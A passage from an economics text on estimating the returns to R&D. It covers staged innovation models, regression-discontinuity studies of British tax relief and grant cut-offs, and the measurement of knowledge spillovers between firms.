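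A negative coefficient on product innovation could also have a statistical explanation. If the same characteristics predict both product and process innovation, the two predictions move together, and their effects are hard to separate in the productivity equation. If the predictions always rise and fall by the same amount, coefficients of 0.3 for processes and −0.1 for products fit exactly as well as 0.1 for each. A negative product coefficient is therefore weak evidence that new products hurt productivity, unless the study has a variable that affects one kind of innovation but not the other. Jordi Jaumandreu and Mairesse looked for such variables, reasoning that new products should raise demand and new processes should lower costs.

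### Variables that affect research but not innovation

Each stage needs a variable that the next stage leaves out. Predicted research is calculated entirely from the firm's characteristics, so if all of those characteristics also enter the innovation equation in the same form, predicted research adds no information. In the French model, market share and diversification help explain research. To use them to estimate α, an economist has to assume that they affect innovation only through research.

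The assumption that market share affects new-product sales only through research is doubtful, because a well-known pump maker can sell a new model more easily than an unknown one. Suppose that 1% more market share raises research by 0.2% and also directly raises new-product sales by 0.05%. If the true α is 0.5, the extra research raises new-product sales by 0.1%, so the total rise is 0.15%. An economist who attributes the whole rise to research estimates α as 0.15/0.2, or 0.75. If market share raised research by only 0.05%, the same direct effect would produce an estimate of 1.5, three times the true value. Besides making estimates imprecise, weak predictors of research therefore magnify the bias from small violations of the assumption.

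Mairesse and colleagues note that theory often gives little guidance on which variables to leave out, and that strong, valid instruments are hard to find. Studies that add exports, management or software to the model need even more instruments, because each additional choice by the firm requires its own source of variation.

Most innovation surveys provide cross-sectional data that cover each firm only once. Economists therefore can't use firm fixed effects to control for lasting differences between firms, such as good management, which may explain both new products and high productivity. D. M. Morris showed in 2018 that such data tend to overstate the link between innovation and productivity.

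Surveys that follow the same firms over time let economists examine the order of events. Wladimir Raymond and coauthors found that earlier innovation predicted productivity in Dutch and French firms, but earlier productivity didn't predict innovation. In Argentina and Mexico, a different team found that more productive firms were more likely to innovate later. Timing alone doesn't establish the cause in either case. For example, a new manager might launch a product one year and reorganize the factory the next. The product launch would then predict a productivity gain that the reorganization caused.

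### Modeling the decision to do research

CDM describes which firms do research but not what they expect to gain from it. Peters, Roberts and colleagues (2017) modelled that expected gain in *Estimating dynamic R&D choice*. In their model, a firm compares its expected future value with and without research this year, and invests if the difference exceeds the cost. They fitted the model to German innovation survey data on manufacturers from 1993 to 2008.

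The payoff to research starts with the chances of innovating. For nonelectrical machinery, the industry that includes pumps, they were as follows. The productivity gains are averages for all high-tech industries:

| Result in the next year | Chance without research | Chance with research | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No innovation | 78.0% | 10.4% | None |
| New product only | 6.1% | 25.2% | 3.6% |
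| New process only | 3.6% | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| Both | 12.3% | 60.6% | 6.6% |

Weighting the gains by their probabilities gives an expected gain of 5.0% with research and 1.1% without, a difference of 3.9%. Demand for machinery is sensitive to price, so in the model this difference raises revenue by about 15.8%. That figure is the gain from doing any research rather than none, so it isn't comparable with the usual elasticity of 0.08. Productivity is persistent, so part of the gain carries over into later years. A firm that does research this year also faces lower research costs next year. Altogether, research raises the value of the median high-tech firm by 6.7% and that of the median low-tech firm by 2.8%.

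The costs come from how often firms start and continue. Peters and colleagues assume that each firm draws a research cost every year from an exponential distribution, with a higher average for firms that did no research the year before. This gives:

chance of doing research = 1 − exp(−payoff / average cost)

For a typical machinery maker, the payoff is €4.7 million. The chance of doing research is 92% with recent research experience and 33% without it. From these figures, the formula implies an average cost of €1.9 million to continue research and €11.9 million to start it.

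In the model, firms invest only when their starting cost is below €4.7 million, and those that start pay about €2.2 million on average. The €11.9 million figure is higher because it also includes projects that nobody undertook, whose costs depend on the assumed shape of the distribution.

Peters and colleagues also used the model to simulate subsidies. In high-tech industries, cutting the cost of continuing research by 20% raised the share of firms doing research by 9 percentage points after ten years and average productivity by 1.4%. An equal cut in the cost of starting research had little effect. A lower starting cost attracts new firms, but it also makes it cheaper to stop and restart, so some firms pause their research.

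These results depend on treating the different innovation rates in the table as effects of research, but the rates are simple proportions, uncorrected for lasting differences between firms. The problem is worse because the survey counts marketing and design for new products as spending, along with R&D. A company that pays to launch a pump it has already developed therefore counts as investing, and will naturally report a new product.

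The cost estimates have a similar weakness. The model assumes that cost draws are independent from year to year, so if a firm keeps doing research because its laboratory is permanently good, this shows up in the estimates as a low cost of continuing. The model predicts that 86% of high-tech firms that do research in one year will do it again the next, but 93% actually did. Permanent differences that the model leaves out could explain some of this gap.

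In 2022, Bettina Peters, Mark Roberts and Van Anh Vuong extended the approach by applying it separately to German exporters and non-exporters. They found a higher return for exporters, whose innovations had a larger effect on productivity. Zhiyuan Chen and coauthors extended it to let research affect productivity both directly and through patents in Chinese high-tech firms. They found that starting research cost about ten times as much as continuing it, and that research raised firm value by only 0.22%, mostly through its direct effect on productivity.

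### What the stages add to a single equation

The stages can show why research has a small effect. If α is 0.5 and π is 0.1, research produces many innovations that add little to output. If the values are reversed, it produces few innovations, but each is worth a lot. A single equation gives only the product, 0.05, in both cases, though a firm in the first case might benefit from choosing better projects and a firm in the second from running its laboratory better.

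The order of the stages is an assumption, and so is the claim that research affects productivity only through the innovation that the survey measures. Engineers may also raise productivity by fixing machines, or by improving a pump too slightly for anyone to report it. Suppose research has a direct effect of 0.02 on productivity and an effect of 0.5 on innovation, and the true effect of innovation on productivity, π, is 0.06. The total effect of research on productivity is then 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.06, or 0.05. A staged model in which predicted innovation varies only with predicted research would attribute the whole effect to innovation and estimate π at 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1.

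In that case, the estimated effect of research would be right, but the estimated effect of innovation would be too high. A government that helped firms adopt existing technology, and so raised innovation by 10% without any new research, would expect output to rise by about 1%, but it would rise by only about 0.6%.

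## Estimates from tax credits and subsidy cut-offs

A tax rule can change companies' research budgets for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Suppose a government makes research cheaper for companies with assets below €86 million. A pump maker with €85 million in assets then has a reason to hire engineers that a rival with €87 million lacks, even though the two have similar customers and orders. If the smaller firm later patents more, better prospects probably don't explain the difference.

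A size limit doesn't help isolate the effect of a tax rule if it also determines which firms get cheap loans, because either the tax rule or the loans could have produced the patents.

### Comparing firms on either side of a limit

Regression discontinuity compares units just above and just below an eligibility cut-off. With a limit on assets, it works like this:

1. Record each firm's assets from before it could react to the rule, and keep the firms fairly near the limit.
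2. Fit one line relating later patents to assets for the firms below the limit, and another for the firms above it. The lines allow for the fact that larger firms patent more anyway.
3. Measure the gap between the two lines at the limit. If one line reaches 0.10 patents a year there and the other starts at 0.05, the estimated effect is 0.05.

In one equation:

later patents = a + b × below + separate lines in assets + c × earlier patents + error

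"Below" is 1 for firms under the limit and 0 for the rest, so b is the jump. Including earlier patents makes the estimate more precise.

The comparison fails if firms can choose which side of the limit they are on. A company with €87 million might sell a warehouse to qualify, and the firms that do so are probably those with the most research planned. This would leave too many firms just below the limit and too few just above, so economists test whether the number of firms jumps there. They also check balance. The rule can't have affected sales, employment or earlier research, so none of these should jump at the limit. Finally, they repeat the analysis at false limits, such as €80 million, where no jump should appear.

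The cut-off often only partly determines who gets the benefit. If being below it raises a firm's chance of receiving the tax break from 20% to 60%, the measured jump reflects a change for only 40% of firms, so the economist divides it by 0.4 to estimate the effect on those firms.

### The British size limit

In August 2008 the United Kingdom doubled the size limits for its more generous research tax relief, raising the limit on assets from €43 million to €86 million. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) compares firms on either side of the new asset limit. Their 2022 working paper, *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, describes the design in more detail.

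Small companies could deduct 175% of their research spending from taxable profit, and large ones 130%. At a tax rate of 28%, spending £100 on research therefore cut a small company's tax bill by £49 and a large company's by £36.40. Small companies without profits could claim cash instead. For newly eligible firms, the user cost of R&D (the after-tax yearly cost of one more unit of research) fell from 0.19 to 0.15.

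Many other programs had used the old limits, but none used the new ones. The government had outlined the change in a 2007 law but announced the starting date only in July 2008, so Dechezleprêtre and colleagues classified firms by their assets in 2007. A firm's 2007 assets still affected its status in 2009 because a company had to meet the new definition for two years before its status changed. The limits also covered sales and employment, but few small companies report them, while 97% report assets.

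The main sample had 5,744 companies with assets between €61 million and €111 million. Most did no research. An earlier draft (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2020) used a slightly different sample, in which only 189 firms filed any patents from 2009 to 2013, so the results depend on a small group. The researchers capped the most extreme values to keep a few firms from dominating the results.

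The number of firms did not jump at the limit in 2007, and neither did sales, employment or capital. Earlier research and patents showed no statistically significant jump either, but the gaps were large enough that the preferred estimates control for them:

| Yearly average per firm | Before the reform | Jump at the limit | Jump as a share of the earlier average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending, 2009–11 | £73,977 | £63,387 | 86% |
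| Patent applications, 2009–13 | 0.066 | 0.052 | 79% |

(The American Economic Association's *Innovation output* (2023) describes the patent gap as roughly 5%, but 0.05 is the number of additional patents per firm.)

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested every whole million from €71 million to €101 million as if it were the limit. The jump in patents was largest at the actual limit, €86 million, and close to zero almost everywhere else. The jump was about the same size when they extended the period to 2015, seven years after the reform. The additional patents don't seem to have been trivial, since the proportional effect was at least as large for patents filed at the European, American or Japanese offices, which cost more than British ones.

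A simple before-and-after comparison of firms below and above the limit gives only half the effect, 0.026 patents a year. The financial crisis began at the same time as the reform and probably hurt smaller firms more. Regression discontinuity avoids most of this problem, because a firm with €85 million was about as exposed to the crisis as one with €87 million.

Being below the limit in 2007 raised a research firm's chance of getting the better rate by only 35 percentage points. Dividing the 0.052 increase in patents by 0.353 gives 0.147 more patents a year for a firm that moved to the better rate. That raises the average from 0.066 to 0.213, an increase of 106% relative to the midpoint. The study's estimate of the fall in user cost is 27% on the same basis, which gives an elasticity of patents to user cost of 3.9 in absolute value. The published paper rules out values below 2 at the 5% level.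 The corresponding elasticity for research spending is 4.1.

It is surprising that patents more than triple when research becomes about a quarter cheaper. Cash probably explains part of this. If a company can't borrow, a tax refund may pay for a project that was already worth doing at the old price. The effects were significant only in industries where companies hold little cash relative to their capital. The 3.9 therefore combines the effects of a lower price and more cash, and a company with plenty of cash would probably respond less. The 2020 draft estimates an elasticity of research spending of 1.3 for companies that were unlikely to be short of cash.

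### Dividing one jump by the other

The two jumps also give an estimate of how patents respond to research:

patents-to-R&D elasticity = 79% / 86% = 0.92

Uncertainty about which firms got the better rate shrinks both jumps by the same factor, so it cancels out of the ratio. But dividing one jump by the other assumes that the reform affected patents only through research. The ratio is too high if firms also spent their tax savings on better managers who brought in more inventions, or on patenting inventions they already had, although the second possibility can't easily explain additional patents seven years later.

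The paper's estimate, which uses the size limit as an instrument for research spending, is about 0.5. Most of the difference comes from the control variables. The £63,387 jump allows for how much research each firm did before the reform, while the instrumental estimate allows only for earlier patents. The instrumental estimate implies a research jump of about £120,000, nearly twice as large, and so fewer patents per pound of research. It is unclear from the data which is right, because part of the larger jump may have existed before 2008.

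| Estimate | Elasticity of patents with respect to R&D |
|---|---|
| American panels, within firms | 0.3–0.6 |
| American panels, between larger firms | 0.8–1.0 |
| British firms, ordinary regression | 0.24 |
| British firms, size limit as instrument | 0.65 |
| The same, controlling for earlier patents | 0.5 |
| British firms, ratio of the two jumps | 0.92 |

The instrument gave a higher figure than the ordinary regression, though it should have given a lower one if good prospects were raising both research and patents. Measurement error may have pulled the ordinary estimate down, or firms short of cash may have had unusually good projects waiting. The difference could also be due to chance, because the size limit is a weak instrument. Its F-statistic, which measures how well it predicts research spending, is about 6, and economists usually want at least 10. The effect of research on patents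 is still positive in a test that allows for this weakness. The range from 0.5 to 0.92 is too wide to show whether returns to research diminish much.

### Cut-offs in grant competitions

Agencies that rank applicants for research grants also create cut-offs. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studies US Department of Energy grants to companies with fewer than 500 employees, awarded through the Small Business Innovation Research program. The data cover more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. A typical competition had 11 applicants and one or two winners. Officials ranked the proposals without knowing how many a separate office would fund, so they couldn't deliberately rank a favorite just above the cut-off.

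First-stage grants of up to $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, according to Howell's 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*. Estimates of the effect on patents vary much more. The National Academies' *The Impact of the DOE SBIR/STTR Programs* says Howell's 2017 paper found at least 30% more citation-weighted patents. Howell's 2019 report for the Department of Energy, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs*, puts the increase at about 250%, relative to an average of 12.

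Taken literally, a 250% increase means about 30 additional citation-weighted patents from a $150,000 grant. A few highly cited patents can add up to that number, and winners that attract investors may spend far more on research than the grant. Howell doesn't observe what the firms spent on research, so the estimate is the effect of winning a grant and can't be converted into an elasticity with respect to research spending.

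Second-stage grants of up to $1 million had much less effect per dollar. They had too few applicants for a comparison around the cut-off, so Howell compared winners with losers, which probably overstates their effect. Each earlier award from the program lowered the effect of a first-stage grant on patents by about 20%.

The effect of winning a grant also depends on the terms of the competition. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell describes a study of US Air Force grants. Winning increased patenting when firms could propose their own ideas, but had no measurable effect on it when the Air Force specified the technology it wanted.

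A program in northern Italy subsidized firms whose proposals scored above a set threshold. *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?* (Bronzini and Iachini, 2014) found no significant increase in investment across the whole sample. Small firms raised their investment by about the amount of the subsidy, but the paper found no additional investment by larger firms, which presumably used the money for projects they would have carried out anyway. *The impact of R&D subsidies on firm innovation* (Bronzini and Piselli, 2016) found that a northern Italian program raised patent applications, again more for smaller firms. Studies of other Italian programs by de Blasio and coauthors (2015) and Mariani and Mealli (2018) found no effect on innovation.

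Public science can also lead to private patents. *Public R&D Investment and Private Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studied medical research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Expert committees score the proposals, but separate institutes for different diseases pay for them. Two equally promising lines of research can therefore get different amounts, depending on what else their institutes have to fund. The study traced links from grants to later patents and estimated that an additional $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. That is about $3.7 million per patent, compared with about $3 million of companies' own research spending in the British study. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the NIH money also produced science that no company patented.

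### Other evidence from tax rules

Most studies of tax credits estimate how much research firms do, not what it yields. Nirupama Rao used changes in American federal rules that affected firms differently depending on their past spending, and estimated an elasticity of research to user cost of about 2. Irem Guceri and Li Liu studied the same British reform as Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, but compared changes over time only among firms that did research after the reform, and estimated 1.6. The British cut-off estimate rose from 2.6 in the 2016 version, *Do tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, to 4.1 in 2022. In all these studies, firms report more research when it costs them less, but an elasticity of 4 is at the high end.

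Credits in individual American states raise a different problem, because companies can move their laboratories. Daniel Wilson found in *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (2009) that state credits raised research within the state, but nearly all of the increase came from other states. Multiplying one state's effect by fifty would therefore greatly overestimate the effect of a national credit. The British reform applied to the whole country, so companies moving research between regions can't explain its effect.

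### Relabelled spending and higher pay

A tax break for research gives companies an incentive to label other costs as research. The incentive is strongest when a firm gets a lower tax rate on all its profits once its research spending passes a threshold. Economists call this kind of threshold a notch. If it is set at 3% of sales, a firm that actually spends 2.8% can qualify by relabelling a few managers' salaries. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied such a rule. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues report that about 30% of the additional R&D was relabelled spending.

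Relabelling makes tax credits seem to raise research more than they do, but it makes research seem less productive. If 30% of the British increase were also relabelled spending, real research would have risen by 60% instead of 86%, and the ratio of the increase in patents to the increase in research would be 1.3 instead of 0.92. The British evidence suggests less relabelling than that. Other recorded expenses should have fallen if firms had moved costs into research, but they showed no sudden change at the limit. Firms also didn't need patents to claim the relief, so relabelling can't explain why they filed more.

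Goolsbee's finding that scientists' pay rose is harder to dismiss. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues reply that patents rose too, and that inventors can move to Britain from abroad. The rise in patents shows that firms did more research, but some of the new spending could still have gone to higher pay. Howell found that first-stage grants raised average wages at the winning firms by about 11%. Howell and J. David Brown interpret this partly as back pay, because small firms short of cash often promise their employees higher wages later.

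A comparison around a cut-off can't detect a nationwide rise in engineers' pay, because firms on both sides hire from the same market. A reform that affects a few hundred firms will hardly change that market anyway. But a subsidy large enough to double national research spending would raise engineers' pay, so its effect per pound would probably be smaller than the British estimate implies.

### Which firms the estimates describe

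A cut-off estimate applies most directly to firms near the cut-off that changed their behavior because of the rule. In Britain these were mainly medium-sized companies that already did research, since the reform had no clear effect on whether firms did any. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found similar results when they included firms up to €40 million from the €86 million limit, so the results aren't specific to companies right at the limit, but they are weak evidence about a company the size of I.B.M.

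The Italian results also show stronger effects for small firms, and Howell found larger effects for younger ones. Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2024), in *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants*, used a cut-off in the first European research subsidy for small firms, which covered many countries and industries. They found sizable effects, and the pattern suggests that the grants eased a shortage of finance. This makes it more believable that small firms often have good projects they can't pay for, but it is also a reason not to apply the same elasticity to large firms. When Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculated the overall effect of the British relief, they assumed a user-cost elasticity of 1.4 for large companies instead of 4.

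That choice matters because large companies do most of the research. Gjymshana et al. report in *R&D tax credits, innovative activity and the targeting approach* that small and medium-sized firms in France are 86% of the companies that receive research tax relief but get only 30% of the money. If the elasticity of research spending were 4 at small firms and 1.4 at large ones, and relief were proportional to research spending, the average elasticity for France would be about 2.2.

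The evidence from cut-offs is much thinner for productivity. Employment was higher at eligible firms after the British reform, but the estimated effects on TFP were positive and too imprecise to test the usual output elasticity of about 0.08. Comparing firms on either side of the limit also misses any benefit that reached both groups. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that companies working on similar technologies also patented more, at least in small fields, so the gain to the country may have been larger than the increase in the eligible firms' own patents.

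## Measuring knowledge spillovers between firms

The extra patents that the British tax relief brought to other companies are a spillover, which is an effect of one firm's research on another firm's innovation or productivity that the second firm doesn't pay for. Spillovers are the usual argument for subsidizing research, since a firm has little reason to spend money on benefits that go to others. They are hard to measure because nobody records what engineers learn from other companies.

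A firm's research can benefit other firms without teaching them anything. Suppose a pump maker's new pump saves a brewery $10,000 a year in electricity and costs $3,000 a year more than the old one. The brewery gains $7,000 a year but learns nothing about pumps. Hall and colleagues call this a pecuniary spillover, because it comes from selling a better product for less than the improvement is worth. A knowledge spillover occurs if a turbine maker's engineers read the pump maker's patent and solve a problem of their own sooner. Both count toward the social return on research, which is the gain to the whole economy, but only knowledge spillovers make other firms' research more productive.

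Productivity regressions tend to mix knowledge spillovers with the gains firms get from buying better inputs. If a brewery buys a better pump and the price index for pumps doesn't adjust for quality, the brewery's measured productivity rises just as if it had learned something. Patents separate the two effects better, because buying a better pump gives the brewery nothing new to patent.

### The spillover pool

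Economists usually represent outside research by a spillover pool, a weighted sum of all other firms' research:

pool of firm i = sum over other firms j of closeness(i, j) × research of j

They add the logarithm of this pool to the patent or output equation, and its coefficient is the spillover elasticity.

Jaffe (1986), in *Technological Opportunity and Spillovers of R&D*, measured closeness by comparing the kinds of patents that firms hold. Each firm has a list of shares F, one for each class of patents:

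closeness(i, j) = sum over classes of F(i) × F(j) / (length of F(i) × length of F(j))

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared shares. Closeness is 1 for two firms with identical shares and 0 for two firms with no class in common. Here are three imaginary firms:

| | Fluid handling | Metals | Electronics | Research capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump maker | 60% | 30% | 10% | $500 million |
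| Turbine maker | 30% | 60% | 10% | $200 million |
| Electronics maker | 0% | 20% | 80% | $1,000 million |

For the pump maker and the turbine maker, the products add up to 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.01, or 0.37. Both lists have a length of √0.46, so the closeness is 0.37/0.46, or 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.25 for the pump maker and the electronics maker, and 0.36 for the turbine maker and the electronics maker. The pump maker's pool is 0.80 × 200 + 0.25 × 1,000, or about $410 million. The electronics maker contributes more than the turbine maker because it spends five times as much on research.

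Only part of what a firm discovers reaches other firms. If that share is the same everywhere, economists can estimate the elasticity without knowing it, because multiplying every pool by the same factor only shifts its logarithm by a constant. But the pool is mismeasured if some industries keep secrets better than others. The formula also assumes that the pump maker learns as much from a dollar of the turbine maker's research as the turbine maker learns from a dollar of the pump maker's.

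Jaffe grouped 328 patent classes into 49 categories and fitted an equation of this form to 432 American firms, using data from 1972–74 and 1978–80:

log patents = a × log R + b × log pool + c × log R × log pool + technology constants + error

Firms whose neighbors did a lot of research got more patents per dollar of their own research spending. The interaction coefficient, c, was positive, so firms with large research budgets benefited most, perhaps because a firm needs its own engineers to understand other firms' research. Neighbors' research both raised and lowered profits and market value. The net effect was positive for firms that did a lot of research, but negative for firms whose research was about one standard deviation below the average.

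The patent result depends on the assumption that neighbors' research doesn't change the share of its inventions that a firm patents. A firm whose neighbors do a lot of research may patent more of its inventions to protect itself, and the regression would count those extra patents as spillovers.

Bernstein and Nadiri (1986), in *Research and Development and Intraindustry Spillovers*, looked at firms' costs instead. They estimated that the social return to R&D was higher than the private return in each of four industries, though the gap varied a good deal.

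### Neighbors in technology and rivals in the market

Research by firms working on similar technology can hurt a firm because those firms are often its competitors. If a rival's new pump takes a pump maker's customers, the lost sales can mask the benefit of what the pump maker's engineers learned from the rival's patents. Economists call this loss business stealing. If it were larger than the knowledge spillovers, firms would be doing more research than is best for society, and subsidies would add to the excess. Jaffe found signs of both effects but could not separate them.

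Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, added a second measure of closeness, which applies Jaffe's formula to each firm's sales by industry. This works because the two measures often differ. The electronics maker shares some technology with the pump maker but none of its customers, while another company may sell the pump maker's customers a pump that works on a quite different principle.

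In their basic model, research by technological neighbors raises a firm's patents, productivity and market value, and research by rivals lowers its market value without affecting its patents or productivity. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the regressions with nearly three times as many firms. The table gives the percentage change in each outcome when the relevant pool grows by 1%:

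| | Neighbors' research, Bloom and colleagues | Neighbors' research, Lucking and colleagues | Rivals' research, Bloom and colleagues | Rivals' research, Lucking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | 0.38 | 0.32 | −0.083 | −0.086 |
| Citation-weighted patents | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.043* | −0.079 |
| Sales, with inputs held fixed | 0.19 | 0.24 | −0.005* | −0.010* |

(An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.)

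Most of this fits the model, except that the effect of rivals' research on patents in the larger sample is negative when it should be zero. Lucking and colleagues suggest that rivals' research makes a firm's own inventions less profitable, so the firm patents fewer of them.

A boom can raise research and productivity throughout a field, so Bloom and his coauthors used tax rules as instruments, a method they describe in their *Supplement to "Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry"* (2013). American states introduced research tax credits at different times and rates. California's began at 8% in 1987 and reached 15% in 2000, while Michigan never had one. The addresses of a firm's inventors show roughly how much of its research takes place in each state, and therefore how much each credit is worth to it. If the electronics maker has its laboratories in California and the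 pump maker is in Michigan, the California credit changes the pump maker's pool without making the pump maker's own research cheaper.

The federal credit also differs between firms, but it is a less convincing source of variation. From 1981 to 1989 it applied to research spending above a base that depended on the firm's spending in the previous three years, and firms without enough taxable profit couldn't use all of it immediately. A firm's tax price therefore partly reflects its past decisions and its current profits, which a boom in its field would also affect.

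### From elasticities to a social return

Two formulas turn the estimates into returns:

social return = output / research capital × (own elasticity + spillover elasticity)

private return = output / research capital × (own elasticity + ½ × loss from rivals' research)

The private return to research includes business stealing, since the firm keeps the sales it takes from rivals, but the social return leaves it out because the firm's gain is its rivals' loss. The ½ comes from assuming that half of a rival's lost market value is due to lower output and half to lower prices.

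In the larger sample, output is 2.345 times research capital for the median firm, the own elasticity is 0.015, the spillover elasticity is 0.231, and the loss from rivals' research is 0.086. The social return is then 2.345 × 0.246, or 58%, and the private return is 2.345 × 0.058, or 14%. The original study found 55% and 21%. In the newer calculation, about three-quarters of the private return comes from taking sales from other firms.

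The gap between 58% and 14% depends heavily on the low own elasticity. With the more usual 0.08, the same formulas give a social return of 73% and a private return of 29%, so the ratio falls from about 4 to 2.5. The formulas also assume that all firms are the same size and equally connected, and that the coefficients are causal. Bloom and colleagues' claim that social returns are at least twice private returns is therefore safer than any particular ratio.

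They also found that smaller firms generate lower social returns, because more of them work in technological niches where few others can use the results. This complicates the case for directing subsidies at small firms. The British evidence suggests that small firms increase their research more than larger firms do when it gets cheaper, but each additional dollar they spend may benefit everyone else less.

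### Whether spillovers have declined

*Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019), the published version of the update, followed 1,985 listed American firms with data up to 2015 and found no decline in how much firms learn from one another. Such a decline could have helped explain why US productivity growth slowed after 2004.

The working paper gives estimates for each five-year period. The estimated social return was about 63% in 1985 and 60% in 2015. Between 1995 and 2004, the estimated effect of technology spillovers on market value was about 48% larger than in the late 1980s, and the losses from rivals' research were 38% smaller. The effect of spillovers on productivity barely changed in those years, so much of the difference probably came from enthusiasm for technology shares during the dot-com boom. By 2010–2015, the estimated effect of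 a firm's own research on its market value was 37% lower than in the late 1980s.

With tax-based instruments, the spillover elasticity of market value dropped from 0.32 to 0.10, which suggests that good news about a technology had been raising both share prices and research throughout the field. The spillover elasticity of productivity, on which the social return depends, rose slightly from 0.24 to 0.29. But a firm that is close to many others is also more exposed to any national change in tax rules. If productivity grew faster in crowded fields than in niches for some other reason, the estimated spillover could partly reflect that difference.

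### Whether knowledge stays near its source

The pools above ignore how far apart firms are. In *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (1992, published as an article in 1993), Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson used citations to test whether distance matters. They took university patents applied for in 1975 and 1980, along with similar corporate patents, and traced the roughly 10,000 later patents that cited them.

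A patent can receive many citations from nearby because its industry is concentrated there. For example, many citations to Stanford's semiconductor patents come from Silicon Valley, where many of the people who work on semiconductors live. The test for localized spillovers therefore pairs each citing patent with a control patent from the same technology class and about the same date that doesn't cite the original. If 12% of the citing patents and 4% of the controls come from the original inventor's metropolitan area, the difference is evidence of localization. Jaffe and his coauthors distinguished citations by the same owner, because a company that builds on its own work isn't receiving a spillover. In their corporate sample from the 200 firms that spent most on research, these self-citations made up 25% of the citations to the 1980 patents.

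Citing patents came from the same country, state and metropolitan area as the patents they cited more often than the controls did. The difference was clearest for metropolitan areas and for early citations. Examiners add some citations to work that the inventor had never seen, but Jaffe and colleagues argue that this noise should make localization harder to detect. These citations would make spillovers look more local than they are only if the citations were themselves more local than real spillovers, which seems unlikely.

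In 2005, Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean challenged the choice of controls. The test matched patents to controls using about 400 broad classes, rather than the patent office's roughly 100,000 subclasses, so the control for a patent on pump impellers might be a patent on garden hoses. If impeller research is concentrated in one city, impeller patents will cite each other locally even if the inventors never learn from their neighbors, and a comparison with hose patents won't account for that. When Thompson and Fox-Kean matched by subclass, the evidence for localization within the United States disappeared, although citations still favored patents from the same country.

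Finer matching leaves many citing patents without a suitable control, so they drop out. It can also remove part of the effect, because the closest controls may come from the same city as a result of earlier spillovers. Later studies therefore used other comparisons. In 2006 Thompson compared the citations that inventors supplied with those that examiners added to the same patents. The inventors' citations were about 25% more likely to match the citing patent's state or metropolitan area. In 2014 Yasusada Murata and coauthors measured the actual distances between inventors and found localization even with finely matched controls.

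In 2020, Ina Ganguli, Jeffrey Lin and Nicholas Reynolds avoided citations by studying disputes in which separate inventors had claimed the same invention at nearly the same time. These inventors were 1.4 to 4 times more likely to live in the same area than matched pairs were. Some of them may have been solving the same local customer's problem, but together with the other results, this finding makes it likely that some localization is real, though the estimated amount depends on the controls.

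### Shared opportunity that looks like a spillover

Suppose a university develops a better alloy, and every company that works with metals raises its research by 10% and becomes 1% more productive. A regression of productivity on neighbors' research would give an elasticity of 0.1, even though no company learned from another. Proximity regressions are especially prone to this error because the patents used to identify which firms might learn from each other also identify which firms face the same opportunities.

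Jaffe's constants for each group of technologies remove differences in opportunity between fields at a given time, and firm fixed effects remove lasting differences between firms. Neither accounts for a new opportunity that affects some fields more than others. In the sample that Bloom and colleagues used, only about 20% of the variation in the pools came from changes within firms, where shared shocks would appear. The update also found that a 10% larger pool of neighbors' research was associated with about 12.5% more research relative to sales at a firm. This could mean that learning from others makes research more profitable, or that everyone in the field was responding to the same news.

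Eberhardt, Helmers and Strauss (2011), in *Do Spillovers Matter When Estimating Private Returns to R&D?*, stopped trying to specify who learns from whom. They studied 12 manufacturing industries in ten rich countries from 1980 to 2005, using a common-factor model:

log output = α × log labor + β × log capital + γ × log K + λ(i) × f(t) + error

Here f(t) is an unobserved influence that changes over time, such as a new technology or a financial crisis, and λ(i) is how strongly it affects a given industry in a given country. An ordinary year effect assumes λ is the same for every industry in every country. The model can include several such influences, and economists can approximate them with yearly averages of output and inputs across all the industries.

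The estimated private return on research was sizable when Eberhardt and colleagues ignored these influences, but "at best modest" when they allowed for them. They interpret the drop as a strong sign of spillovers, but the factors combine spillovers with every other shared shock, so the model can't show how much of the drop is due to learning. The model may also remove too much. If most changes in an industry's research follow international trends, removing those trends leaves mostly measurement error, and the estimate of γ shrinks toward zero. The result is stronger evidence against estimates that ignore other firms than for any particular size of spillover.

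A better solution is to find extra research money that arrived for reasons unrelated to the technology. Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan did this in 2022 with the US Department of Energy grants to small firms that Howell also studied. Some states add their own money when a local company wins a federal grant, so two equally good proposals can receive different amounts depending on where the companies are. A technology gets extra money if its winners happen to be in states that match grants.

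Myers and Lanahan then counted later patents by everyone in the affected and related technologies, so they didn't need citations to trace the knowledge. They estimated that for every patent the grant recipients produced, others produced three more. About 60% of the spillovers occurred within the United States, and many were in technologies quite different from those the grants had targeted.

The state programs are a more believable source of variation than changes in neighbors' research budgets, provided the states didn't adopt them because local technologies were about to grow quickly. The 3 to 1 ratio is based on patent counts, so it isn't directly comparable with a ratio of returns. Some of the additional patents may be worth little, and others may protect rivals' versions of the same invention. The ratio also comes from small energy companies whose projects the government had chosen,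 so it doesn't contradict the finding that small firms generally produce fewer spillovers.

### What the choice of closeness measure changes

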